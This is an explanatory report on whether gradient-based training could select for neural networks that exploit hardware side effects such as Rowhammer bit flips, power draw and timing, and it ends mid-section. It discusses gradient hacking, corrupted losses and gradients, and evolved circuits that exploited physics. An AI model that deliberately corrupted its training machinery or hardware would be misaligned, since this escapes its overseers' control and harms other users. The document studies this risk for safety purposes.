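# Whether gradient training can select for hardware exploits that never affect the loss

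## What a hardware side effect is and what it means for training to select for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training automatically adjusts them until the program does its task well. The program runs on physical chips, which draw power, give off heat and radio noise, take a certain time over each step, and occasionally disturb data in nearby memory. These are hardware side effects, meaning physical consequences of running the network that are not part of the computation its program specifies. AI safety researchers have asked whether training could favour a network because of such an effect, and so unintentionally produce a system that exploits the machine it runs on.

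Suppose two versions of a network give identical outputs on every training example and get identical scores, but running the second disturbs nearby memory cells that hold another user's photographs, which play no part in training. Would training ever move from the first version to the second because of the disturbance? The answer seems to be no, since nothing in the training process registers the photographs. The difficulty is mostly in defining what "because" means here and in being sure that the disturbed cells play no part in training.

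### How training changes a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the machine uses multiplication and addition to combine an input, such as a passage of text, with successive layers of weights. This produces an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The training program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

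To do so it needs the gradient: a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the change in the loss that would follow from a slight change in that weight. With a single weight the whole cycle fits in a few lines. Let the network multiply its input by a weight w, and let the loss be the squared distance between the output and the right answer. If w is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the output is 6 and the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so a slightly larger w would lower the loss. The weight update moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, and on the next forward pass the output is 7.6 and the loss 5.76. For a full network the rule is the same,

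θ ← θ − η∇f(θ),

where θ is the list of all the weights, f is the loss as the program defines it, ∇f is the gradient and η is the step size.

An engineer could measure the slopes by changing each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, an essay on whether systems that learn only by prediction could become dangerous, points out that a network with a million weights would need 1,000,001 runs for one gradient. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass goes through the program's operations in reverse order and applies the chain rule of calculus to each, which is where the product 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 came from.

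Where the right answer comes from depends on the kind of training. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by guessing the next word of existing text. The training program hides the word, then compares it with the guess. Somebody probably wrote that word years earlier, so the network can't change it while guessing, except by corrupting the machine that stores it. The essay calls this "postdiction" to distinguish it from forecasting something that has yet to happen.

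In reinforcement learning, the network takes an action, such as moving a robot's arm or writing a piece of code, and then receives a reward that scores the outcome, rather than a correct answer to copy. Policy gradients, a common family of methods, raise the probability of the actions the network tried in proportion to the reward that followed. They don't require a formula for how an action led to a reward, so if a robot's random twitch starts a chain of events in the room that ends in a reward, the twitch becomes more likely, whatever the chain was. That chain runs through the physical world, which includes the computer. Many current language models are trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning.

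### What the machine does besides computing

Every time a transistor switches, it uses a little energy, which ends up as heat. How many transistors switch depends partly on the numbers the chip is multiplying, so two sets of weights can draw slightly different power on the same task. Changing currents also emit electromagnetic radiation. *Lend Me Your Ear*, a security paper whose abstract appears in the blog post *Side Channels Are Common*, found that the microphones built into ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from the machine's computations, and that this leakage can survive the compression of an internet call.

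Another side effect is timing, since a computation may run faster or slower depending on its data and on what else the chip is doing. A related one is the order of memory operations. Parallel processors often carry these out of sequence to save time, and earlier tests had shown that they do this more when neighbouring cores are busy. *Memory DisOrder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how one program can use this reordering to infer another's activity without a clock. Software can therefore read this effect, whereas most of the heat leaves the building through the cooling system.

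Memory disturbance is the side effect that matters most here, and its best-known form is Rowhammer, which researchers first documented in 2014. Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in tightly packed rows. *Rubber Mallet* (Adiletta, Weissman and colleagues, 2025) explains that each time a program activates a row, the electrical disturbance drains a little charge from nearby cells. The memory refreshes its cells at regular intervals, so ordinary use does no harm. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, the losses add up and flip a bit in a neighbouring row, changing data the program never accessed.

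For about a decade this was a problem for the memory attached to ordinary processors. Then Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that it also affects graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large networks. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA cards, spending about thirty hours on each bank. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with at least one in every bank tested, and none on the A100 or the RTX 3080. A single flip in the wrong place can ruin a network. In the 16-bit format that many models use for their weights, changing one bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. When they flipped that bit in a randomly chosen weight of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, its accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and they needed fewer than ten attempts.

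NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. But *GPUThor* (2026) describes GPU attacks that cause up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier ones, and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence on GPUs.

All these flips came from code written to cause them. On the A6000, flipping one bit took more than 12,300 activations of a single row. The experiments prove that a program on AI hardware can corrupt memory it never writes to, but they don't show whether running a network normally would ever do so.

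The opening example also calls for caution because a side effect can only be a trait of particular weights if it varies with the weights, and much of a machine's physical behavior does not. In a plain network of fixed size, the program reads the same memory addresses in the same order whatever the weights are. The weights change the numbers being computed, and therefore the power draw, but they hardly change the pattern of access. In networks that send different inputs through different parts, or that write answers of varying length, the weights have more effect on which memory the machine reads and how often. The two versions in the example are therefore easier to imagine in these networks than in a plain network of fixed size.

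### Acting through the outputs and acting through the machine

Designers give a network certain outputs, such as probabilities, motor commands, or text that other software turns into web searches or running code. Any other effect the network has on the world comes through the machine it runs on.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that engineers build computers to a specification so that the machine's physical states follow the program's computation. On a perfectly built machine, nothing inside a computation could affect the outside world until the computation finished and produced an output. Real machines are imperfect, and a computation that made the hardware violate its specification might open what Cohen and Hutter call a side channel. They think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, because manufacturers work hard to keep hardware within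 its specification under normal activity. This fits Rowhammer, where the hardware does violate its specification but making it do so took deliberate effort. It fits heat and radio emission less well, since a chip in perfect working order produces both all the time. The claim is safer if it covers only effects that feed back into the computation.

Some writers call the line between a system and its surroundings "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held mind and matter to be separate. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, for instance, analyses agents by supposing a "Cartesian boundary" between agent and environment. In these terms, an output crosses the boundary at a point the designers created for it, while a hardware side effect crosses somewhere else.

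With modern agents, it is easy to confuse a hardware side effect with an effect of the model's outputs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "Cartesian agency" for a common arrangement in which developers first train a model to predict text and then connect it to an engineered runtime that gives it tools. Suppose such an agent writes a Rowhammer program and has the runtime execute it. The damage to memory is physical, but the agent caused it through its outputs. The program is text that the agent produced in the ordinary way, so reinforcement learning can reward it like any other text. This report concerns the harder case, in which the network's own forward pass does the hammering and its text gives no sign of it.

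*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* makes a related distinction between "within-universe" consequences, which would follow just the same if the algorithm ran under encryption in a sealed bunker on the ocean floor, and "4th-wall-breaking" consequences, which pass through the rest of the world. This distinction helps determine whether something belongs to the computation at all. But it puts a robot's arm movement in the same category as a flipped bit, and for hardware exploits we need to distinguish the two, because only the arm movement is an output.

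### Selection for and selection of

When we say that training "selects" some networks over others, the word "selects" is ambiguous in a way biologists know well. The philosopher Elliott Sober cleared up the ambiguity in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) using a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder with several horizontal partitions, whose holes get smaller from the top partition to the bottom one. It contains balls of different sizes. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are green. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom.

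There was selection for small size, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes. There was also selection of green balls, because the balls that reached the bottom were green, but there was no selection for being green. If the small balls were painted red, the same balls would land in the same place. In general, there is selection for a trait when the trait's own effect helps determine what survives. Selection of a trait requires only that the things that survive have it, which may be because it accompanies something else.

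Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for also applies to training, even though training changes one network's weights in small steps instead of sorting many balls. Suppose the weights that disturb the photographs also encode a useful fact about French grammar. Training keeps those weights because the fact lowers the loss, and the disturbance stays too. An engineer who saw logged memory errors climb for weeks might wrongly conclude that training was rewarding them. This is the same mistake as watching green balls pile up and concluding that the toy is sensitive to colour.

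Training selects for a hardware exploit only if the values of the trained weights depend on the hardware flaw. In the discussion beneath *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, one participant considers a single weight, number 9,876, with the value 1.2345. It has that value because the best-scoring model happens to have that number in that position. The weight might also be part of a strategy for exploiting Rowhammer, so that training on slightly different chips, without the flaw, would have produced a different number. Both explanations can be true at once.

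Another participant in that discussion objected that a model can have a trait that training did not select for, because the easiest design that scores well includes it. In Sober's terms that is selection of the trait, and it is a real possibility. The photographs are just as corrupt whether or not training selected for the exploit. A finding that training does not select for hardware exploits would therefore be evidence about what drives training, but it would not guarantee that no trained network has one.

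### Where the effect ends up

Whether training can select for an exploit depends more on what the hardware side effect reaches than on its physics. Suppose running a network flips one bit somewhere in memory.

If the bit belongs to the photographs, the effect doesn't change the loss, the gradient, the weights, or any later training examples or rewards. Given the same data and random numbers, training would take the same path on chips without the flaw. In most set-ups, the heat and radio noise that a text predictor gives off are effects of this kind. This report is about whether gradient training can select for such effects.

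The flipped bit might instead be in the memory that holds the loss. The realised loss, which training uses, would then differ from the nominal loss, which the program defines. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* discusses a case in which, for certain values of the weights, merely running the model corrupts the machine and leaves the wrong bits where the loss is stored. A flip in the stored gradient or in the weights would disturb training just as directly. Such effects clearly influence training, but whether training could then select for more of them is a separate question. An accidental flip is at least as likely to ruin a run as to make its loss look better.

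Or the flip might not affect the current training step but change a later one, by altering a training example still waiting in memory or the record used to compute a reward. This kind of feedback doesn't require broken hardware. The essay gives the example of a system that learns to predict share prices while its owners secretly monitor its internal expectations. When it keeps expecting a share to rise, they decide the share is cheap and buy it, and the price rises. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Over many rounds, its predictions of a fall are often wrong and its predictions of a rise seldom are, so it gradually stops predicting falls. This feedback doesn't depend on the system's official output, and would also occur if the owners inferred its expectations from the chip's power draw.

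The same physical effect can therefore influence training in one set-up and not in another. A chip's heat does not affect a network that is learning to predict words in old books. But if the same chip controls a robot that earns more reward for finishing sooner, and the chip slows down when it gets too hot, as many chips do, the heat affects the reward. Choices made outside the weight update can also make a physical effect matter, for instance when a company trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest electricity bill.

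## Why an effect outside the loss gets no push from the gradient

The simplest case to analyse is a side effect that never affects training, like the flipped bit among the photographs. Let s(θ) be the size of the side effect when the network has weights θ, for instance the number of photograph bits that flip during one forward pass. Can training favour weights with a large s because s is large?

The update rule, θ ← θ − η∇f(θ), uses only the old weights, the step size and the gradient of the loss. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the right answers, so two networks that give the same outputs on all the training data have the same loss, even if one flips a thousand bits and the other flips none. A difference only in s, such as the number of bits flipped, doesn't enter the rule, so it can't be the reason that training arrives at one network and not the other. The reason must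 be something else, such as the initial random weights or the order of the examples.

Two networks with the same loss can still have different gradients, which makes the argument easy to misapply. Suppose a network outputs the product of two weights, u and v, and the correct output is 2. The output is 1 both when u = 1 and v = 1 and when u = 2 and v = 0.5, so the squared-error loss is 1 in both cases. But the slopes for u and v are −2 and −2 in the first network and −1 and −4 in the second, so training will take different paths. If only the second network happened to disturb memory, an observer might attribute the difference to the disturbance. However, the slopes come from the multiplication and would be the same on a chip with no flaw.

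In a real network most weights affect both the outputs and the machine, so the disturbance s will change during training. Over one small step it changes by about −η∇s·∇f, where the dot means multiplying the slopes of s and f for each weight and adding up the results. That sum may be positive or negative. On a second chip with the opposite flaw, any weight change that increases the disturbance on the first chip would reduce it by the same amount. The weights would follow the same path on both chips, because the disturbance doesn't affect the loss, and the disturbance would grow on one chip while it shrank on the other. If training were selecting for disturbance, the two paths would differ.

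### A network with two weights

In a smaller example, a network has two weights, a and b, and b does nothing except cause a side effect. The network outputs a, the right answer is 1, and the loss is (a − 1)². The program also multiplies b by a long list of numbers and discards the products. These multiplications draw power, and on a hypothetical flawed chip, a larger b disturbs more memory.

The loss (a − 1)² has slope 2(a − 1) with respect to a and slope zero with respect to b, because it doesn't depend on b. If gradient descent starts at a = 0 and b = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the first three updates move a to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. After twenty updates, a is about 0.99 and b is still 0.5.

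In practice, training estimates the slopes from a batch, a small random sample of the examples, so the estimates vary from one update to the next. This noise can move a weight a long way even if its slopes average out to zero, but it doesn't move b, because the slope for b is zero on every batch.

It matters that the slope is exactly zero and not just very small. Many large networks train with a modified update rule called Adam. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on the software behind the Olmo language models, gives the change in each weight as

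−η × (average recent slope) / (√(average recent squared slope) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. For b the top line is zero, so Adam leaves b alone too. But suppose b had a steady slope of one millionth. With ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the fraction would be about 0.99, and b would move nearly as fast as a weight with a steady slope of 1. Adam rescales each weight's slope by its own typical size, which means that a faint but consistent influence on the loss can move a weight a long way. An engineer who argues that some side effect is harmless because it "barely" affects the loss has therefore not shown that training is indifferent to it.

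Most training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it multiplies b by 0.999 each time, b falls from 0.5 to about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and about 0.003 after 5,000. Many real runs use weaker decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, and b would still be about 0.485 after 1,000 steps. Weight decay removes the side effect only if the effect depends on b being large, as it does on the imaginary chip but may not on a real one.

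If b reduces accuracy, the gradient pushes it toward zero. Suppose the discarded products leak slightly into the output and add 0.01·b² to the loss. The slope for b is now 0.02b, so with the same step size each update multiplies b by 0.998, and after 1,000 updates b is down to about 0.07 without any weight decay. An exploit in a real network could raise the loss in a similar way, because the weights it uses are unavailable for anything else. In a network with plenty of spare weights, the increase might be close to zero.

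Gradient training therefore neither strengthens nor weakens a side effect that stays out of the loss, except that it mildly weakens the effect if the weights responsible decay or interfere with useful work. Such a side effect can still survive training. In the version without decay or an accuracy cost, b started and finished at 0.5, and the trained network disturbs exactly as much memory as the random one did. Training will also keep a weight that causes a side effect if that weight does something useful.

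*Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, a post about whether a network could steer its own training, objects that discussions of the subject often treat the network and its training as abstract mathematics, when both are Python programs running on operating systems and hardware with known bugs. This is a fair objection to a proof that assumes perfect hardware, but the two-weight example doesn't assume that. The chip can have any number of flaws as long as they don't affect the weights, the data, the gradient or the loss. If they do, the argument above no longer applies, and finding out whether they do requires inspecting the actual machine.

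### What the weights can change on the machine

Training that neither favours nor penalises an exploit might still produce one by chance. The likelihood depends on how much of the machine's behaviour the weights control, and their effect on power consumption is the best measured.

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues measured the power an NVIDIA A100 GPU drew while repeatedly multiplying large matrices of the same size. They changed only the numbers in the matrices. The GPU drew about 398 watts when every entry was random and about 239 watts when all the entries in a matrix were the same. They attribute the difference to the multipliers, which switch few transistors when they receive the same number twice in a row but switch them constantly when the numbers are random. An AMD processor showed a smaller effect,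 drawing 188 watts with random entries and 158 watts with identical ones.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tried many more input patterns, again mostly on an A100, and changed its power draw by almost 40%. Using zeros and sorting the numbers by size both lowered it. The time per multiplication stayed the same to within microseconds. They saw similar trends on two other data-centre GPUs, the older V100 and the newer H100.

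Gregersen and colleagues plan to investigate whether sorting a network's weights would reduce its power use. An engineer can reorder the neurons within a layer, moving each neuron's connections with it, and the network will compute the same function apart from tiny rounding differences from adding numbers in a new order. If sorting does reduce power, the sorted and unsorted networks will be a practical example of two networks with the same outputs but different power use. Gradient training would not favor the lower-power order, because both orders give nearly the same loss, so somebody would have to sort the weights deliberately or add power to the loss.

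The largest differences in these experiments come from matrices that no working network contains, such as those filled with zeros or a single repeated number. When Gregersen and colleagues used random numbers and varied only their spread, power use hardly changed. So weight decay that halved every weight in a network would probably save very little electricity.

Timing measurements point the same way. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a comparison of two ways to move data between GPUs. One looked faster until the engineers noticed that its test weights were whatever happened to be in memory. They then timed the same multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 with different weight values. A grouped multiplication, which handles several matrices together, took 31.1 milliseconds with weights drawn from a bell curve, 18.9 with all zeros, and 20.6 with a single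 repeated value. With weights spread evenly over a range, it took 31.7 milliseconds, 2% longer than with the bell curve. This was a single run that didn't isolate the cause, but a plausible one is that a GPU at its power limit lowers its clock speed, so numbers that need less power can be processed faster.

The weights affect power use and sometimes speed, though the differences among realistic networks are probably small. Rowhammer instead requires control over which memory the machine reads and how often.

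*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) aims to run neural networks on a cloud computer without letting its operator learn anything from the pattern of memory accesses. Matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90% of the computation in many networks, doesn't leak information this way because it performs the same operations whatever the numbers are. Small steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can leak information. In the Torch code the paper examines, the program writes a new value only when the old one is at or below the threshold, so the pattern of writes shows which neurons are active. An attacker who sees every memory access could use this pattern alone to identify the handwritten digit in the network's input with 97% accuracy.

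That is a serious leak, but it gives the weights very little ability to cause hammering. The program goes through the neurons in turn, and the weights determine only whether it writes to each one, whereas Rowhammer requires activating a single row thousands of times. Caches make hammering even harder. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory, so if a program reads the same address repeatedly, most of the reads never reach main memory.

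Ordinary programs can hammer memory by accident. On some servers with several processors, the traffic that keeps the processors' caches consistent activates memory rows often enough to count as hammering, even during normal benchmarks. But if training a dense network (one that uses all its weights on every input) did this, it would do so with nearly any weights, because the hammering would come from the program and the server.

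In sparse networks, the weights have more control over what the hardware does. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. The router's weights therefore influence which expert weights the machine reads and how much work each GPU receives. *MoEcho* (2025) describes attacks that recover this information from outside. One infers how busy each expert is from cache use and execution time. Another pushes the experts' pages out of memory, lets the model run, and times the reloading of each page, which reveals which experts were active.

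A router has considerable control over how work is distributed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a system in which all the experts on one GPU share a single limit on incoming work. With 16 experts on a GPU and 25% spare capacity, one expert could receive about 20 times its average share if the others were quiet enough, though the paper gives no evidence that a trained router ever goes this far. When the engineers divided the same total work among 16 experts in a hundred different ways, the most uneven divisions ran about seven percentage points slower than the most even ones. Partly for this reason, developers often add a term to the loss that penalises uneven routing, and routing is then no longer outside the loss.

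Output length is another exception. A language model performs a forward pass for each token it writes, so weights that produce longer answers make the machine read its memory for longer. This only happens when the model generates text, as in reinforcement learning, and not when it predicts the next word of existing documents. Longer answers also don't help much with hammering, because they add passes without fitting more of them between two refreshes.

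### The odds of finding an exploit by accident

Suppose an exploit works only if k particular bits among the stored weights have particular values, and those bits are effectively random with respect to the exploit. Each bit is right with probability 1/2, so all of them are right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If ten 16-bit weights must match exactly, k is 160 and the probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. If each of the ten needs only the right sign and a rough size, which might take four bits, k is 40 and the probability is about one in a trillion.

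Training has many chances to hit an exploit, because each update produces a new set of weights and a large network has many places where an exploit could sit. With N sets of weights and M places, the chance of hitting the exploit at least once is at most N × M × 2⁻ᵏ. A million updates (about 2²⁰) and a trillion possible places (about 2⁴⁰) multiply the bound by 2⁶⁰. The bound then no longer shows that the 40-bit exploit is unlikely, but the chance of hitting the 160-bit one is still below 10⁻³⁰. The real number of tries is smaller, because successive updates leave most of the weights almost unchanged.

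The estimate depends on k, which is unknown for a real exploit inside a forward pass. The term 2⁻ᵏ is best read as the fraction of all possible weight settings that produce the effect. For hammering in a dense network, that fraction may be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether the fixed order of memory accesses already causes hammering. In a mixture-of-experts model, it could be anywhere in between. The estimate also treats weights as random, which is a rough assumption because trained weights are not. But if the exploit is unrelated to the task, there is no obvious reason why learning the task would set the exploit's bits correctly more often than chance.

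Useful skills also involve millions of bits, but training finds them without such luck because it doesn't have to get all the bits right at once. Consider someone trying to guess a 40-bit code. If a display shows how many bits are right, they can change one bit at a time, keep each change that raises the count, and have the code after at most 40 changes. If the display shows nothing until the whole code is right, they should expect to make about a trillion random guesses. A network that is slightly better at French grammar has a slightly lower loss, so training can build the skill in small steps.

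An exploit that doesn't affect the loss gets no such help at any stage. Having half of the required bits does not lower the loss. Often it has no physical effect either, since activating a row 6,000 times on hardware that needs 12,300 activations flips no bits. If chance supplied the remaining bits, the photographs would start to change while the loss stayed the same. A person who guesses the code at least finds out and can stop guessing, but training would carry on exactly as before. If the exploit's bits are in weights that also do useful work, later updates will probably disturb some of them and break it. If they are in idle weights like b, the exploit will last until weight decay erodes it.

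This makes an elaborate accidental exploit very unlikely, which fits Cohen and Hutter's view that computations seldom break a computer's specification by accident. The argument is much less reassuring about crude effects. Every network draws some power and gives off some radio noise, so k is practically zero for these effects. If some untargeted form of memory damage needed only five bits to be right, one random network in 32 would cause it, and training would not specifically select against it as long as the damage didn't affect the loss.

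## Checking whether the effect really stays out of the loss

An engineer can check whether a side effect stays out of the loss by listing everything that goes into a weight update and asking whether the effect could change any of it. For a next-word predictor, the list includes the current weights, the batch of text, the intermediate results from the forward pass, the gradients, Adam's running averages, and the random numbers that pick the next batch. It does not include another user's photographs or the electricity bill.

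Strictly speaking, heat often fails this check. When thousands of parallel threads on a GPU add up numbers, the order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first, and therefore on how hot and busy the chip is. The order affects the result because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A hotter chip can therefore change the last digits of a gradient, and after many updates two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

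Training would select for heat only if the rounding differences pushed the weights towards values that produce more heat, and there is no reason why they should. So an engineer who finds that a side effect can reach the update also needs to know whether it pushes the weights towards more of that effect. This depends mostly on how the training method calculates which way to move the weights.

### The loss in the program and the loss on the machine

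*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) recommends backpropagation over trial and error partly because it gives some protection against exploits like Rowhammer. A commenter objected that if hammering memory improves the loss, the gradient will push in that direction. The objection is intuitive, since the gradient is supposed to show how to lower the loss.

In his reply, Byrnes considers the case where running the network corrupts the stored loss, so the realised loss F(θ) differs from the nominal loss f(θ). Backpropagation computes ∇f, not ∇F, so training "won't necessarily walk its way towards the minimum of F". The commenter accepted this.

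The reply works because the backward pass covers only the operations in the program, and none of them is "disturb the neighbouring row". The slope isn't calculated from the recorded loss either. In the first section's example, the slope of 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16 came from the output, the right answer and the input. If a flipped bit changed the recorded loss from 16 to 0, the slope would still be −16 and the weight would move by the same amount.

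A network with one weight shows how much the training method matters. Let the network output w itself and let the right answer be 1, so that the nominal loss is f(w) = (w − 1)². Suppose that a faulty machine corrupts the loss when w is between 3 and 3.1, so that the realised loss F is 0 there and equals f everywhere else. At w = 3.05, the nominal loss is about 4.20 and the realised loss is 0. Backpropagation uses the slope of f, which is 2 × (3.05 − 1) = 4.1. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves w out of the faulty range to 2.64, and the realised loss rises from 0 to about 2.69. The next update moves w to about 2.31, and w keeps falling towards 1.

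Trial and error would stay. Suppose the training program changes w at random and keeps a change only if the recorded loss goes down. At w = 3.05 nothing can beat a recorded loss of 0, so w never moves again. This method can also find the fault from outside. If w is 2.64 and the random changes are anything up to 0.5 in either direction, one proposal in ten lands between 3 and 3.1, and the program accepts it. (The honest solution at w = 1 also has a loss of 0, so the search ends at whichever it hits first.)

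Numerical differentiation, which changes each weight slightly and reruns the network, also measures F. Suppose w is 2.99, just below the faulty range, and the program compares the recorded losses at 2.97 and 3.01. These are about 3.88 and 0, so the measured slope is about −97, and increasing w appears to reduce the loss sharply. With a small step size of 0.0005, w moves up to about 3.04, into the faulty range. There the recorded loss is 0 at both test values, so the measured slope is zero and w stays where it is. Backpropagation at 2.99 gives a slope of 3.98 and moves w down. The two methods should agree on a working machine, but here they move w in opposite directions. However, numerical differentiation is unreliable near such a sudden drop in the recorded loss. With the earlier step size of 0.1, the same slope would move w to about 12.7.

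According to the essay, if a network trained by backpropagation finds a successful Rowhammer strategy, training is just as likely to drop it as to keep it. This is a fair guess about exploits in general, but it need not hold for every one. In the example, training drops the exploit at once because f happens to be steep there. If f were flat between 3 and 3.1, w could stay in that range for a long time, for the same reason that an idle weight keeps its starting value.

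Byrnes also suggests, as a brainstorming idea, a more general principle: backpropagation may push a system to do the right thing for the right reason, rather than just to do the right thing as trial and error does, as long as the program differentiates only through kinds of processing that its designers endorse. Rowhammer is an easy case because nobody would write a derivative for it. Byrnes has no proposal for harder cases, such as an assistant that earns approval by telling people what they want to hear.

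### When the fault reaches the prediction

The argument so far assumes that the fault corrupts only the recorded loss. Backpropagation takes its list of operations from the program but reads their inputs from the machine's memory. If the fault corrupts those inputs, the machine no longer computes the true slope of f.

Suppose the fault instead overwrites the stored prediction with 1, the right answer, whenever w is between 3 and 3.1. The error is then 0, so the slope is 2 × 0 = 0 and w stops changing. Gradient training therefore keeps the exploit indefinitely, just as trial and error would.

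However, nothing drew w into the faulty range. At 2.99 and 3.2 the slopes are 3.98 and 4.4, exactly as on a machine without the fault, and both push w down. Whether w gets caught depends on where its steps land. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at w = 4 goes to 3.4 and then 2.92, skipping the faulty range. A run that starts at 3.55 goes to 3.04 and stops there.

This weakens Byrnes's reply. By Sober's test, training has selected for the fault in a limited sense, since w is still 3.04 because of what the fault did. Weights that drift into such a region also stay there. If a large network had many such traps, its weights might get stuck in more and more of them over a long run, even though the gradient never pointed towards one.

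A weight can escape the trap more easily in real training. Each weight in a real network is updated using many examples, and it freezes only if the fault wipes out the error on all of them. If the fault affects one batch in a hundred, the other ninety-nine still move the weight. Many training programs also use momentum, which repeats part of the previous update. If each update repeats nine tenths of the last one, the run that landed on 3.04 continues to about 2.58 and escapes. Weight decay also frees the weight, since multiplying w by 0.999 at each step takes it from 3.04 to below 3 in 14 steps.

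A fault can also trap a weight without making the error zero. Weights and errors are usually stored as floating-point numbers, which keep the sign in a single bit, so flipping that bit in the error turns a decrease in the weight into an equal increase. Suppose the fault flips the sign of the error whenever w is between 2.9 and 3, and the step size is 0.01. A weight decreasing towards 3 reaches 3.02 and then 2.98, where the flipped sign sends it back up to about 3.02. It then keeps moving back and forth across 3, and the fault occurs on about half the updates.

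Byrnes concedes that Rowhammer could corrupt the gradient calculation, but claims that training generally won't lock the corruption in and then search for variations that corrupt the calculation more reliably. The frozen weight and the bouncing weight are exceptions to the claim about locking in, but not to the claim about searching, because no update in either example makes the fault wider, more frequent or more reliable. Even locking in the corruption would require a fault in a rather convenient place, since most corrupted numbers are wrong and a huge error would move the weights far from their current values.

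### Searches that run on the real machine

Engineers have used trial and error to design real hardware and have recorded the results. An evolutionary algorithm does this by running each design in a population, scoring it, and copying and altering the best scorers to make the next generation. It needs no formula for how a design works, so any physical effect that raises the score can help a design survive.

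The best-known case is a circuit from the University of Sussex, described in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the cells and described its wiring with 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock would make this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude shorter than the periods the circuit had to distinguish.

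He started with 50 random strings of bits. For each one, the equipment configured the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage for each frequency. The further apart the averages were, the higher the score. The best design went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring with an average of 2.7 mutated bits each. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

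To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 had to be left free, and several of these had no chain of connections to the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although its output wasn't connected to anything. He thinks these cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, both of which digital circuit designers try to exclude. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best design's score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit also worked properly only within the 10°C temperature range in which it had evolved.

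Thompson's search still depended on small improvements. Earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, and they failed. A score measured on the real machine can reveal an exploit, but unless partial success raises the score, the search again has to guess the whole code at once.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connections by setting programmable switches on a circuit board. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency.

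Some other circuits scored well but produced weak, unsteady signals when examined with an oscilloscope. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

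In both experiments, selection acted on physical effects that no designer had specified, but those effects all changed the score. The coupling between Thompson's cells changed the output voltage, and the radio waves were the output. The experiments are strong evidence that a search which measures F will exploit the machine, but no evidence that it will favour an exploit that leaves F unchanged. Thompson could fix the other 68 cells without changing the circuit's behaviour, so the final score gave no basis for preferring one physical effect in those cells over another.

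Neither experiment trained a neural network or compared the search with backpropagation. Jakob Foerster did both in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). A linear network only multiplies and adds, so mathematically a single layer can do the same job as a stack of them. Neural networks normally put a nonlinear step between layers, which lets them represent more complicated patterns.

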